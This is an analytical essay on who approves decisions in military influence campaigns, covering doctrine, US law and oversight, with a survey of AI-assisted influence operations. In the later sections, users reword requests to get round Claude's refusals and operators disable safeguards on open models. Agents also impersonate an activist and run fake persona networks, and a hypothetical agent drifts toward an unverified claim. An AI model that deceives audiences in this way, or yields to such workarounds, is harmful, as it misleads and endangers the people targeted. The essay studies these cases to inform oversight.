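# Human and machine decisions in military information operations: who decides, and how much autonomy is acceptable

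## What information operations are and which decisions they involve

Information operations are military activities meant to affect what adversaries and other foreign audiences know, believe and decide. Armed forces have long used leaflets, radio and loudspeakers for this, with people writing the scripts, choosing the audience and giving the order to broadcast. Software can now do much of that work. *Artificial Intelligence as a Force Multiplier in U.S. Military Information Campaigns*, an article from CSIAC, a US Defense Department information centre, reports an example from Cyber Fortress, a US exercise held in Virginia on a simulated internet. The attacking teams used AI to write messages in several languages, post comments, watch the reaction and change whatever was not working.

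People who argue about which decisions a person must still make if software can write and send a military's messages often have different decisions in mind, such as whether to run a campaign at all or whether to publish a particular post. A campaign involves at least eight decisions, and the case for keeping a person in charge is stronger for some than for others.

### The terms

NATO and the Pentagon have defined "information operations" differently. In NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Information Operations* (2023), they are a staff function: officers analyse, plan, assess and coordinate whatever the force does to affect the will, understanding and capability of adversaries and other audiences. NATO calls these actions "information activities", and any unit can carry one out, provided that it is meant to affect how people think. The older American definition referred to using the tools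 themselves to influence or disrupt an adversary's decisions while protecting one's own. It once covered five tools: psychological operations, military deception, electronic warfare, operations security and computer network operations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the Pentagon now prefers the phrase "operations in the information environment" and intends to drop the older term from its dictionary. Outside NATO and the Pentagon, most people still use "information operations" to mean the activities.

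Psychological operations (PSYOP) are the part of information operations that tries to persuade. The US military defines them as planned operations that convey selected information to foreign audiences to influence their emotions, motives, reasoning and ultimately their behaviour in favour of American objectives. Military deception is a separate activity. An earlier edition of the same primer, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2018), distinguishes PSYOP, which is meant to influence and persuade, from military deception, which is meant to deceive.

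Between 2010 and 2025 the official American name for PSYOP was military information support operations, or MISO. The Army thought the old name sounded threatening, according to Federal News Network's *Army Nixes Psy-Ops* (2010). On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), restored the old name with immediate effect. He argued in a memorandum, *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (Department of War, 2025), that the old name fits the work better, ends confusion and serves his aim of reviving a "warrior ethos". He wanted the switch completed by 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year.

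DefenseScoop (2025) counted the change among many Pentagon rebrandings under Hegseth. But the point about confusion has some support, since the Congressional Research Service had already noted reports that the 2010 name caused administrative confusion and that some services had gone back to "PSYOP" on their own. The memorandum changes very little legally. Hegseth wrote that the two terms mean the same thing wherever existing statutes say "MISO", so rules written for MISO also apply to PSYOP.

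The US Army is merging its psychological operations and information operations specialists into one branch. Wasickanin (2026), in *The U.S. Army's Bold New Approach to Psychological Operations and Cognitive Warfare*, describes a new qualification course whose first 44 graduates finished in April 2026. The older course dealt mainly with messages to large populations, for instance to discourage insurgent recruitment. Students now use AI to practise influencing an enemy commander's next decision. Wasickanin is an Army public affairs officer giving his own views, and he is enthusiastic about the change. Still, the shift he describes matters for any rule about approval, because a campaign aimed at one general and his staff raises different worries from one aimed at a city.

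Cognitive warfare is the broadest of these terms. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Cognitive Warfare* (2023) describes it as activities that affect attitudes and behaviour by influencing, protecting or disrupting how individuals, groups or whole populations think, to gain an advantage over an adversary. In *The Brain Is Both the Target and the Weapon*, Krewson (2025), who helped to write NATO's concept, also counts machine cognition among the targets. She treats information operations, psychological operations and public affairs as only some of the means of cognitive warfare, which she calls "the fight itself". NATO officials mostly discuss cognitive warfare as something that adversaries do, but the foreword to a research report by NATO's Chief Scientist calls for investment in the ability both to defend against it and to conduct it.

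The term "cognitive warfare" is so broad that it does not help much in deciding who should approve what, because nobody orders cognitive warfare as a whole. A commander or minister can approve an influence campaign, which is a series of messages and actions aimed at changing the attitudes or behaviour of a chosen audience.

### Eight decisions in one campaign

In an invented example of such a campaign, a multinational force has troops in a country at its government's invitation. One evening a forged video spreads through local messaging channels. It shows the colonel who commands one of the national contingents ordering his soldiers to shoot two detainees. Headquarters staff know that the colonel spent that day at a meeting in the capital, in front of forty witnesses, but their technicians need until the next afternoon to show how somebody made the video. They don't know whether his soldiers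 have mistreated detainees on some other day. By ten at night a crowd stands at the gate of the contingent's base. An AI system on the staff's network could draft a denial in three languages within a minute, post it, and answer comments until morning.

Much of the vocabulary for the decisions the staff must now make comes from NATO's 2015 *Allied Joint Doctrine for Psychological Operations* (AJP-3.10.1), in an edition with British additions. The British government has since withdrawn that edition as no longer current, but it still describes the work clearly.

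1. *Objective.* Calming the crowd, clearing the colonel's name and keeping the host government's consent are different aims, and a message that serves one can hurt another. Under the doctrine, planners begin by asking what effect the commander wants and what part it plays in the overall plan. Silence is also an option. Staff may recommend no answer at all to hostile propaganda, and here a denial would carry the accusation to people who have never seen the video.

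2. *Target audience.* The force could address the people at the gate, the whole town or the ministers in the capital. NATO's definition of psychological operations confines them to "approved audiences", so somebody has to agree to the audience as well as to the message. How well the staff understand that audience is another matter. The British additions rank the research in three tiers. The best is scientific fieldwork in the local language, which can take six months. Below it comes direct contact without that rigour (the example is a soldier asking a baker what might sway his neighbours), and at the bottom sits desk research on the internet, which yields only "assumed information". At ten at night the staff have the internet. An AI system that reads ten thousand posts gives them far more desk research, but it does not turn it into fieldwork.

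3. *Theme and truthfulness.* The theme is the main point that the messages make. "The colonel was in the capital that day" is true, and journalists can check it. "Our soldiers do not harm detainees" is a stronger line, and headquarters does not know whether it is true. NATO insists on true information for a practical reason: one exposed falsehood can discredit later messages, including the honest ones.

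4. *Declared or hidden source.* The force can sign its denial, publish it unsigned, or make it look like the work of a local newspaper. Practitioners call these white, grey and black operations. NATO's own are generally attributable to the alliance or to a partner. The British additions remark that black campaigns have tended to succeed less often than white ones and may damage the credibility of other sources.

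5. *Wording.* This is the decision that people hand to a language model most readily, and it is less innocent than it looks. If the local word for "detainee" can also mean "hostage", a fluent translation of the denial concedes a crime.

6. *Release.* The release decision lets a particular message reach its audience. The staff can publish at ten, with a crowd outside and no technical proof, or wait until the next afternoon and publish with the proof attached. The doctrine pushes release authority down to the lowest suitable level so that forces can use short-lived opportunities. How far down it may go is a question of law and national policy.

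7. *Replies to the audience.* Under the denial, a resident asks whether the colonel's men were in her village last month. The honest answer is that headquarters has not checked. Every reply repeats on a small scale the choices about theme, wording and release, and there may be thousands of replies before dawn. Armies have met a version of this problem before. The small teams that talk to residents face to face may adapt their scripts to the situation, but only within guidelines from higher headquarters.

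8. *Assessment, and the choice to continue or stop.* By midnight two hundred thousand people have seen the denial and the crowd has grown. NATO's 2023 doctrine separates a count of what the force did (leaflets printed), a check on whether it did what it planned (500 leaflets out of 500 handed out), evidence that the audience changed, and the commander's largely subjective judgement of success. Software handles the first two easily. They are also the two that reveal least about the crowd at the gate.

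In real campaigns, these decisions are not always made in order, and a later one can reopen an earlier one. Suppose the staff tell the system to make the comments less angry. It tries several phrasings and finds that the unverified line about soldiers never harming detainees works best. If it keeps using that line, the software has made a choice about truthfulness while following an instruction about wording, possibly without any officer having considered the question.

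### Agents, and the loop

The system in the example is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without an instruction for each one. Agents are usually built on language models. Unlike a translation program, an agent can be given the goal "bring down the anger about the video" and then draft, post, read the comments and redraft. US special operations forces have already asked industry for agents that can do influence work.

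Military writers usually describe a person's role by its position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses and acts. With a human in the loop, an AI agent cannot post until an officer approves. With a human on the loop, it posts unless a supervising officer steps in. With the human out of the loop, it posts without approval or supervision.

In the opinion essay *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University, add a further position, the human "near the loop". This person leaves the machine to work within a limited niche and moves into or onto the loop as circumstances require. In the video case, the agent might answer questions about road closures by itself and pass anything about detainees to an officer.

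In the same essay, the two researchers argue that no clear standard exists for how much human involvement is enough, which should worry anyone who relies on these labels. For example, an officer who approves four hundred replies an hour is in the loop by definition, but she has only nine seconds for each reply and is probably not deciding much.

They also think that final approval comes too late if algorithms have already made the choices that shaped it, such as how to position forces or rank targets. In an influence campaign, the choice most likely to be made this way is the audience. An officer who approves a message to young men in one district may never learn that the system also considered their parents as an audience and dropped them.

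So the loop labels describe individual decisions better than whole systems. Annett and Giordano (2025) similarly argued in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that a system may be autonomous in particular functions without being autonomous as a whole. The force in the example could keep an officer in the loop for the theme and on the loop for the wording, and let software count views unsupervised, so no single label would fit the whole arrangement.

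### Automation, autonomy, authority and accountability

Arguments about AI in the military often run these four together.

Automation means that a machine carries out a task. A program that posts an approved statement at seven in the morning is automated but makes no choices. Autonomy means that the system selects its own actions, as an agent does when it picks which comment to answer and how. Authority is the right to decide, which a commander or a law gives. Accountability means that somebody has to explain the result afterwards to a superior, a court or the public, and bear the consequences.

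Autonomy, authority, influence and accountability can each be present without the others. The agent that chooses the unverified claim about detainees exercises autonomy without authority, because nobody permitted that claim. The officer with nine seconds per reply has full authority but very little influence over what goes out. If the false claim comes to light a month later, superiors may hold the colonel accountable for it, even though the colonel never saw it.

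Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe how such gaps open. In their account, the machine at first only supplies analysis, and a person visibly decides. Then it begins to filter, rank and frame the options before anyone sees them, while the pace of operations leaves less time for reflection, and the decision-maker becomes a supervisor. With still more autonomy, the human choices that matter are made earlier, during design and authorisation. Authority is then spread across designers, commanders and operators, which makes it harder to say whose act the result was. Annett and Giordano call the effects on people's judgement measurable but report no measurements, so their account is a plausible mechanism and not yet a finding. It does show why saying "a human remains responsible" settles so little, since we can know whom to blame without knowing who chose the words.

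### How influence differs from the use of weapons

Most of the argument about keeping humans in the loop has been about weapons, and it only partly applies to information operations. A shell's effect is physical, but a message works only through the mind of the person who receives it. According to NATO's psychological operations doctrine, that person filters the information through preconceptions, interpretation and bias before perhaps passing it on. Even careful wording therefore can't determine a message's effect. The same denial may reassure a shopkeeper and convince his neighbour that such a quick, polished answer proves guilt.

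The effects of an information activity are also hard to measure. According to NATO's information operations doctrine, there is a delay between an activity and its effect, and staff cannot always reach the audience to ask. Even when an operation succeeds, it is hard to tell how much the information activity contributed. The doctrine includes a British account of the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan used social media to spread images suggesting that Armenian morale was collapsing. The account describes the campaign as contributing to Azerbaijan's decisive victory, but does not separate its effect from that of Azerbaijan's fast advance and effective use of drones, which alone could have broken morale.

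Information activities can also affect people outside their intended audience. A commander can estimate the blast radius of a bomb, and NATO has a standard method for estimating collateral damage, but the alliance did not design that method for information activities. Before approval, staff have to predict a message's side effects in some other way and present them to the board that coordinates targets. NATO's older doctrine already included a warning to commanders that psychological effects would arise outside their area of operations. Krewson writes that "information has no borders". She is describing the exposure of NATO's own societies to hostile campaigns, but the alliance's messages cross borders just as easily. A denial written for one town can appear on the evening news in the colonel's home country and reach voters whom PSYOP staff had no permission to address.

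These differences give reasons both for and against delegating decisions to machines. A clumsy post seldom kills anyone, and the force can publish a correction, so it is reasonable to allow software more freedom with messages than with missiles. But a human on the loop is a safeguard only if they can notice an error in time to stop it. A strike on the wrong building usually becomes apparent quickly, whereas the wrong message may look successful for weeks. Its views may rise and the comments may be friendly while the people it was meant to calm interpret it differently and others copy it to places a correction won't reach.

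## Who may approve an influence operation today

An American influence campaign needs several approvals from different people. The head of the Pentagon normally approves a *programme*, which sets the campaign's aims and limits. A lower-level commander approves a *series*, the messages and actions that pursue one objective with one audience. Someone lower still can have the authority to approve a single *product*, such as a leaflet or a post. The fullest public account of this chain is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Information Support Operations*, a doctrine manual of November 2014. Later non-public guidance may have changed the details, though statutes Congress has passed since 2014 still refer to programmes and plans.

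| Approval | What it settles | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Programme | Objectives, possible audiences, themes to stress and to avoid, how the US will acknowledge authorship, types of media, funding | The secretary, if the programme is part of a larger plan; the under secretary for policy, if it stands alone |
| Execution | Permission to start in a particular theatre | The President and the secretary, through an execute order |
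| Series | The messages and actions for one objective and one audience | The lowest level of command that the secretary has authorised |
| Product | One leaflet, broadcast or post | Whoever holds that power by delegation |

### From programme to single message

A programme starts with a combatant commander, the general or admiral in charge of US forces in a region or for a worldwide function. The commander's staff send the draft through the Joint Staff to the secretary's office, where the assistant secretary for special operations reviews it and consults other departments. After the programme is approved, the commander must still wait for the execute order before starting it. The order also specifies who may approve series and products from then on.

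The psychological operations unit then studies an audience from the programme's list, designs a series and tests whether people understand and accept its arguments. The unit's commander reviews the series first, judging whether it can achieve the objective and whether its messages fit together. The papers then go from one staff section to the next until they reach the person with final authority, who must agree before production may start.

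An officer quite low in the chain of command can hold final authority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want combatant commanders to delegate it to the "lowest practical level", which may be the commander of a fighting unit, and they warn that commander against adding needless staff checks. In Afghanistan, the deputy chief of staff at the US headquarters approved products for the American task force that ran these operations. According to U.S. Air Force (2016) doctrine, national authorities normally have the final say on themes, but they usually delegate even that to a regional or task force commander.

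Suppose the colonel in the forged video were American and his force were under US command. His headquarters could publish its denial at ten at night if the execute order had delegated product approval to that level and the programme listed the townspeople as an audience. But if the programme named detainees among the themes to avoid, the local commander could not approve the denial, however urgent. An instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lists some programmes already approved for short-notice work, such as evacuations, drug interdiction and disaster relief, but a false accusation of murder does not fit neatly into any of those examples.

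This chain suits small campaigns. For Operation Martillo, which was meant to stop smuggling through Central America, a small American team developed five radio messages for Guatemala, few enough for a commander to read properly. An AI agent that answers comments writes its replies after the approval, perhaps thousands of them, and a manual from 2014 does not settle whether each reply is a new product or part of an already approved series.

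The manual does help in one respect, since planners should point out any gap in policy or authorisation when they want to use a new medium or delivery method. A planner who applied this to an AI agent would tell her superiors that software would write the replies. If she wrote only "social media", which her programme already permitted, her superiors might give the same approval without considering the agent.

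### Lawyers, ambassadors and intelligence staff

Several people review a campaign without having the power to approve it. The commander's lawyer, called the staff judge advocate, advises on legal authority and limits, but the commander decides. The relevant law includes the laws of war, any agreement with the host country, and American copyright law, which restricts a unit's use of popular songs in its radio messages.

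An American ambassador has more power over influence operations than other departments outside the Pentagon, which can only make recommendations. In peacetime the ambassador directs and coordinates what all American agencies do in the country, and may restrict psychological operations there. The programme or the larger plan states when a commander needs the ambassador's agreement. The embassy is therefore the only reviewer outside the Pentagon that can stop a campaign in a particular country, at least where the rules require its agreement.

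Intelligence staff supply most of what the approving officer knows about the audience, and later much of the evidence on whether the campaign worked. That evidence can be weak. The Joint Chiefs of Staff report that in Afghanistan, messages about the gap between insurgents' words and deeds led many fighters to leave the battlefield. They attribute this account to "various sources" and give no numbers, nor any way to separate the effect of the messages from that of military pressure on the same fighters. The task force had a section of social scientists and analysts to measure results, but this meant it was assessing its own work.

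In December 2019, Congress created a senior adviser to oversee all military information operations, under the U.S. Code's *Principal Information Operations Advisor* provision. The adviser sets standards for when the US acknowledges its operations and coordinates with the State Department and the intelligence agencies. In a January 2021 amendment, Congress told the Pentagon to name a body to measure the effect of these operations, and required that it be independent of the units that carry them out.

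However, the adviser is not much of an outside check. According to RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities*, the secretary gave the job to the under secretary for policy in October 2020. Under the 2014 manual, the same official approves stand-alone programmes.

### Instruction 3607.02 and its revision

The Department of Defense's rule for these operations is Instruction O-3607.02, *Military Information Support Operations (MISO)*, dated 13 June 2016. Its text is not public. The public entry lists only the title, a contact number and a notice that the document is controlled. Readers need a departmental certificate to open it.

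When Hegseth restored the name "psychological operations" in December 2025, he also ordered the under secretary for policy to revise this instruction and set a deadline of 30 September 2026 for the whole change. On 5 September 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Instructions* page still listed the 2016 version under its old title, with no recorded change.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the existing instruction mentions AI, but it is older than today's language models, so it is unlikely to contain detailed rules for AI agents. The revision may not add any. In his memorandum, Hegseth did not mention AI and asked only that the instruction be made consistent with the change of name. The under secretary could satisfy that order by replacing one term with another.

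### Foreign audiences only

Psychological operations by definition address foreign audiences, and the US military may not use them to persuade Americans. When psychological operations soldiers help at home, for instance by broadcasting safety information after a hurricane, they work for a civilian agency that supplies the themes and approves every message.

Congress has also banned the Pentagon from spending money on clandestine operations "designed to influence" American politics, policies or opinions, or media that American organisations produce for Americans. The ban is in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which contains the law on the armed forces.

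The word "designed" matters online because a message written for a foreign audience may quickly reach Americans too. Congress dealt with this spillover separately and less strictly, by telling the Pentagon's adviser on information operations to run a "rigorous risk management process" for it. An operation can therefore expose Americans to its messages without breaking the ban, as long as nobody meant to influence them. A campaign's design is harder to judge if software adjusts the wording to whatever spreads furthest and some of the people spreading it are American.

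### Covert action and section 1631

American law treats a government influence campaign as covert action if it aims to affect political, economic or military conditions abroad and the government intends to hide its role. Covert action requires a formal finding by the President. The law exempts "traditional military activities", but for years it was unclear whether a deniable military influence campaign in a country at peace qualified.

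Congress answered in section 1631 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020. Under subsection (c), a clandestine military operation in the information environment "shall be considered a traditional military activity". The definition covers operations that the President or the secretary has authorised and that the government does not intend to acknowledge. Such an operation must also serve at least one of four purposes:

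- to carry out part of an approved military plan;
- to defend the US, its allies or its interests against attacks or hostile influence;
- to support hostilities or other military operations involving US forces;
- to support operations short of hostilities, outside areas of fighting, for purposes that include "influence".

Any military influence campaign would probably pass at least one of the four tests. The requirement that the President or the secretary authorise the operation is the firmer limit.

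In *Covert Military Information Operations and the New NDAA*, Chesney (2019), a law professor at the University of Texas, explains that Congress used "clandestine" for two kinds of operation that older usage kept separate. A clandestine operation was one that nobody should notice, while a covert operation might be noticed but its sponsor could deny it. Chesney concludes that the section covers what most people would call covert action by the military, and deliberately keeps it outside the covert-action rules.

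Chesney is surely right about the practical effect of section 1631. Without subsection (c), lawyers would have kept arguing about campaigns far from any war, and some commanders would have hesitated. Formally, though, the section confirmed a power that the secretary already had, since Congress also wrote that nothing in it expands the secretary's authority or authorises any particular operation.

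The exemption also changes who hears about an operation. Congress asked for quarterly briefings to its defence committees on significant operations, including every clandestine one. Chesney thought that too slow, and pointed out that sensitive cyber operations already required notice within 48 hours. Three years later Congress added a similar rule for psychological operations. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary must notify the defence committees within 48 hours after the military begins a new plan that a combatant commander has approved, or changes the scope of an existing one. The notice describes the objectives, audience, methods, personnel and cost. Because it comes after the operation has started, the committees take no part in the approval.

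### Ruses, perfidy and threats of terror

International law allows a good deal of deception during an armed conflict. The main modern text, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses of war, including decoys, mock operations and misinformation. For example, a force may broadcast fake radio traffic to make the enemy expect an attack from the north. The US has not ratified the Protocol, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law.

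The Protocol forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing enemies by inviting them to trust in a legal protection and then betraying that trust. A force commits perfidy if it sends a false offer of safe surrender and shoots the soldiers who come out. The Protocol also forbids threats of violence whose main purpose is to spread terror among civilians, such as a text message telling a city that bombers will destroy it tonight.

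Most influence campaigns take place outside armed conflict, where the law of armed conflict does not generally apply. Even when it does apply, these rules do not cover lies that seriously harm civilians without luring a soldier into a trap or threatening anyone with violence.

### The campaign against China's vaccine

Reuters reported in June 2024 that the US military had run a secret social media campaign from spring 2020 to mid-2021 to discredit Chinese medical aid, particularly the Sinovac vaccine, in the Philippines. Reuters identified at least 300 fake accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that matched descriptions from former officials. The accounts posed as Filipinos, and many used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". The military later extended the campaign to Central Asia and the Middle East, where it spread the claim that Chinese vaccines might contain pork gelatin and so be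 forbidden to Muslims.

People chose the objective, the audience, the themes and the false identities. Reuters traced the approval to the Pentagon. Jonathan Braga, the commander of US special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed for the campaign. At least six senior State Department officials responsible for the region objected that a health emergency was the wrong time to spread fear. Their objection could have stopped the campaign in earlier years, but in 2019 Mark Esper, then secretary of defence, had signed a secret order that let commanders bypass the State Department in psychological operations against China and Russia. Congress passed section 1631 the same year.

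The Pentagon defended its work by pointing to China's campaign, which falsely blamed the US for the virus. Answering that campaign was a legitimate aim, but it did not require attacking a vaccine when Filipinos had few others to choose from. The Biden White House ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages in 2021. Public health experts condemned the operation, and Philippine senators opened an inquiry after the report. Reuters later reported that the Pentagon had admitted "missteps" to the Philippine government. It is not known how many people refused a vaccine because of the messages, since a dengue vaccine scandal had already damaged trust in 2017.

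The case suggests that a human approver is not enough. Officers with the authority to approve the campaign did so over the objections of the people who best understood what it might do. No AI agent evaded its supervisor. The campaign lacked a reviewer outside the military who could reject it, and another approval from within the same command would not have been a substitute.

### NATO and Canada

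Unlike an American plan, a NATO operation plan needs the agreement of all 32 member governments in the North Atlantic Council, and any one of them can block it. The plan sets the framework for psychological operations, and commanders then release messages within it, much as they do in the American system. NATO also prefers attributable operations, which leaves less room for the kind of campaign that Americans ran in the Philippines.

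An American commander in a multinational force has obligations to both systems. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell such commanders to follow alliance doctrine that the US has ratified, carry out multinational plans only as far as international law and agreements with host countries allow, and ask the secretary for guidance where appropriate. In the video case, an American officer on the multinational staff might find that the alliance's plan permits the denial but US guidance doesn't address it.

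An approval chain can fail when commanders decide that it does not apply to them, as happened in Canada. In April 2020, the Canadian Joint Operations Command prepared an information campaign for use on Canadians during the pandemic, partly to discourage civil disobedience. Neither the government nor the cabinet had asked for it. General Jonathan Vance, then the chief of the defence staff, stopped the campaign. Canada had rules for information operations, and the command's leaders were supposed to seek permission. A retired general, Daniel Gosselin, investigated and found that they had believed they needed no approval from above, as the *Ottawa Citizen* reported in 2021.

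### What the Pentagon's AI rules cover

The best-known American rule on military AI is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities and autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover software that writes posts and replies to comments. The directive does cover non-kinetic force, meaning force without a physical blow, but only when it comes from a weapon system. A denial posted on a town's messaging channel is not part of a weapon system in any ordinary sense.

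The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, cover both combat and non-combat uses. They call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Two of them apply directly to influence software. People must exercise appropriate judgement and remain responsible for a system's use, and they must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Both requirements are sensible, but neither specifies whether anyone must read a message before release, or which officer must do so.

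In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth called for much faster adoption, including AI agents for planning and battle management. He also ordered officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. Some AI companies forbid influence work in their terms of use. Under a contract with that clause, the company's ban would no longer apply, and only the law and the military's own approvals would limit such work.

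None of this is a policy on AI in influence campaigns. RAND's researchers interviewed experts and held a workshop with people who do this work. They found that no department-wide plan addressed generative AI for influence and that the authorities for using it were unclear, and they recommended guidelines for AI-generated output. They used the department's old name, so their finding probably predates the January 2026 strategy. But that strategy is a general push to adopt AI and does not supply the guidelines they recommended. The trade publication ExecutiveGov describes a narrower rule, under which the Pentagon's chief information officer should define metadata requirements for AI-generated content. That would help someone later identify what a machine had written, but it does not establish who should have approved it.

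Unlike most critics, RAND's researchers thought the Pentagon was buying AI tools for influence work too slowly and in too scattered a way, and that debate about ethical limits distracted from practical obstacles. The buying process they describe also leaves a gap in control. Units can use their operating budgets to buy commercial AI tools or services, which is quick because the approval chain is shorter. RAND recommends that individual units or organisations also buy the tools made specifically for influence work. A unit might then need a commander's approval for each series of leaflets, but could acquire the model that drafts them, along with its habits of phrasing and argument, through an ordinary purchase.

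## What AI systems already do in influence campaigns

In most of the AI-assisted influence campaigns that investigators have documented, people chose the aim, the audience and the position to promote, and software wrote the messages. In some, the software also chose which posts to react to, or talked with people who thought it was human. Reports from 2026 describe a few campaigns in which AI agents also chose the topics. Advertising agencies, state media, propaganda offices and political groups ran most of the documented campaigns, and armed forces ran hardly any. The campaigns are therefore better evidence of what the software can do than of how much armed forces already delegate to it.

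Much of the evidence comes from AI companies, because they can see what their customers ask a model to do. Two reports from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, give the fullest accounts. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) includes one commercial influence service, and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine campaigns. Anthropic can see a campaign while someone is building it, but not what happens after the material is published. It also chose its most notable cases, so they are not a representative sample.

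Anthropic rated the reach of the nine campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content that stayed within one community on one platform) to Category Six. A high score doesn't mean that the content changed anyone's mind.

| Campaign | What the AI did | What people decided | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial influence service (2025 report) | Chose whether over 100 accounts would like, share, comment on or ignore a post, and wrote the comments | The clients' political aims | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts; nothing went viral |
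| French advertising agency | Wrote or rewrote articles for about 70 false news sites | The political slant for each audience | Category Two |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Turned talking points into scripts and posts | Topics and talking points | Category Four |
| False news for rural Bangladesh | Invented headlines and stories in batches | The party to support, the audience, the schedule | Category Three |
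| Iranian opposition network | Posed as a real activist in live conversations | Doctrine, sources, banned words | Category Two |
| Kenyan political posts | Polished posts in batches of 50 | Topics, arguments and hashtags | Category One |

The radio campaign has the highest rating in the table because a station broadcast its content every day and local news outlets carried it. Across the nine campaigns, Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material. Most of the content drew little or no genuine response. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but hardly anyone outside the network reacted to them.

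### Wording, truth and release

The French agency had Claude rewrite the same news story in opposite political directions for different audiences, and whoever was paying determined the slant. The agency fits well with a January 2023 prediction by researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford, recounted in Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, that generative AI would bring more actors into influence work and lead to more outsourcing.

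In a campaign tied to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. Here a person decided to remove the caveats, whereas in the example of the forged video, the worry was that an agent would drift towards an unproven claim while its supervisors weren't looking.

Claude also refused some requests outright, but a determined user can usually get around a refusal by changing the request. The man running the radio campaign wanted to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. When Claude declined, he switched to claims from anonymous sources. Claude also refused several requests from a Turkish technology company that was building a platform to manipulate Malaysian elections, and the company negotiated milder wording until it could continue.

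In Bangladesh, a single operator largely automated the decision to release false news stories. One program prompted Claude for 15 headlines and three invented stories at a time, and a second could publish the finished videos on a schedule set a month ahead. The operator authorised release only once, before Claude had written the stories. He wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found at least 300 false stories and describes the operation as semi-autonomous.

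### Reactions, replies and audiences

The commercial service in Anthropic's 2025 report went further, because the model routinely made small tactical choices. It looked at real users' posts and decided what each false account should do, in keeping with that account's political character. The clients' messages supported or undermined European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests, according to The Hacker News (2025). Anthropic thought they resembled state campaigns but could not confirm a link to any government. Nothing went viral, but this is weak evidence of failure because the operator wanted accounts that lasted and sounded moderate.

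The Iranian opposition network shows why reach is a poor measure of harm. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. An AI agent read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts to learn his style and then talked politics with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to a machine. The network also sorted people inside Iran by city, age, politics and arrest history. A few dozen conversations would rank very low on the Breakout Scale, but somebody in Tehran who speaks frankly to an impostor may be risking prison.

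That network gave its agent long-term memory files with standing instructions, so the agent could keep producing material without a person directing each session. The network also had a committee that approved content, which is feasible for articles but hardly for each line of a live chat.

In another campaign, which Anthropic attributes with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operator set Claude's mission once, in a file used across hundreds of sessions. The mission was to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. He used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, and the testimony did not mention the Emirates.

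AI also helped with planning and assessment. Three Iranian propaganda institutions used Claude to draft campaign plans, doctrine manuals and lists of targets, work that would normally need a staffed office. The Turkish company used it to build a system that profiled voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. The system's dashboards counted views and likes from its own false accounts, so the figures were not a reliable measure of public support. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account.

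OpenAI has also found this kind of work among its users. In October 2026, its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation that hid behind invented journalists and a think tank. Nearly all of these campaigns hide their source, and people chose to do this before they started using the software.

### Campaigns run by agents

AI companies have no record of people who download a model and run it on their own computers. American officials and security researchers described several influence campaigns run this way in *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. Operators in Iran, China and Israel took freely available Chinese models, in most cases switched off the safeguards, and used hundreds of agents to open accounts and post about politics with very little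 human involvement. The Iranian campaign posed as ordinary Americans and gained nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of 2026. The officials spoke anonymously, and a follower count does not show how many people read or believed the posts.

Maor Sellek, co-founder of IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company behind one of the Israeli campaigns, said that the model chose the topics and wrote the texts, according to ynet's *צבאות הבוטים" של איראן וסין, החשש בארה"ב*. Some accounts backed Israel's prime minister and others opposed him. Sellek called the campaign a defensive experiment and conceded that the company should have told the platforms. Meta called it an apparent attempt to create inauthentic accounts across several platforms and said it had removed most of them. Okaz's *هل تحوّل الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى سلاح في حرب النفوذ؟* reports that the company had bought 10,000 accounts, that about 1,000 became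 active, and that they had limited success in engaging users.

Anthropic's own tests suggest a reason for that limited success. The company asked Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, to run two simulated campaigns. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the results, reports that the model did better than its predecessors but still needed substantial human direction for most steps. It was poor at managing networks of personas and coordinating their posts. With its safety training in place, it refused both tasks from the start. These results are compatible with Sellek's account, since an agent can run a campaign without supervision and still run it badly. Newer models may do better.

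### The GoLaxy documents

The most ambitious system on record is "GoPro", a propaganda system from the Chinese company GoLaxy, which outsiders know mainly from the company's own papers. A research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010. In August 2025 two professors at Vanderbilt University, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, publicised nearly 400 leaked pages about its work. GoPro is supposed to collect millions of items from social media each day, build psychological profiles, and generate personas and messages to suit them. If it works as described, the software takes over much of the work of choosing audiences as well as writing the messages.

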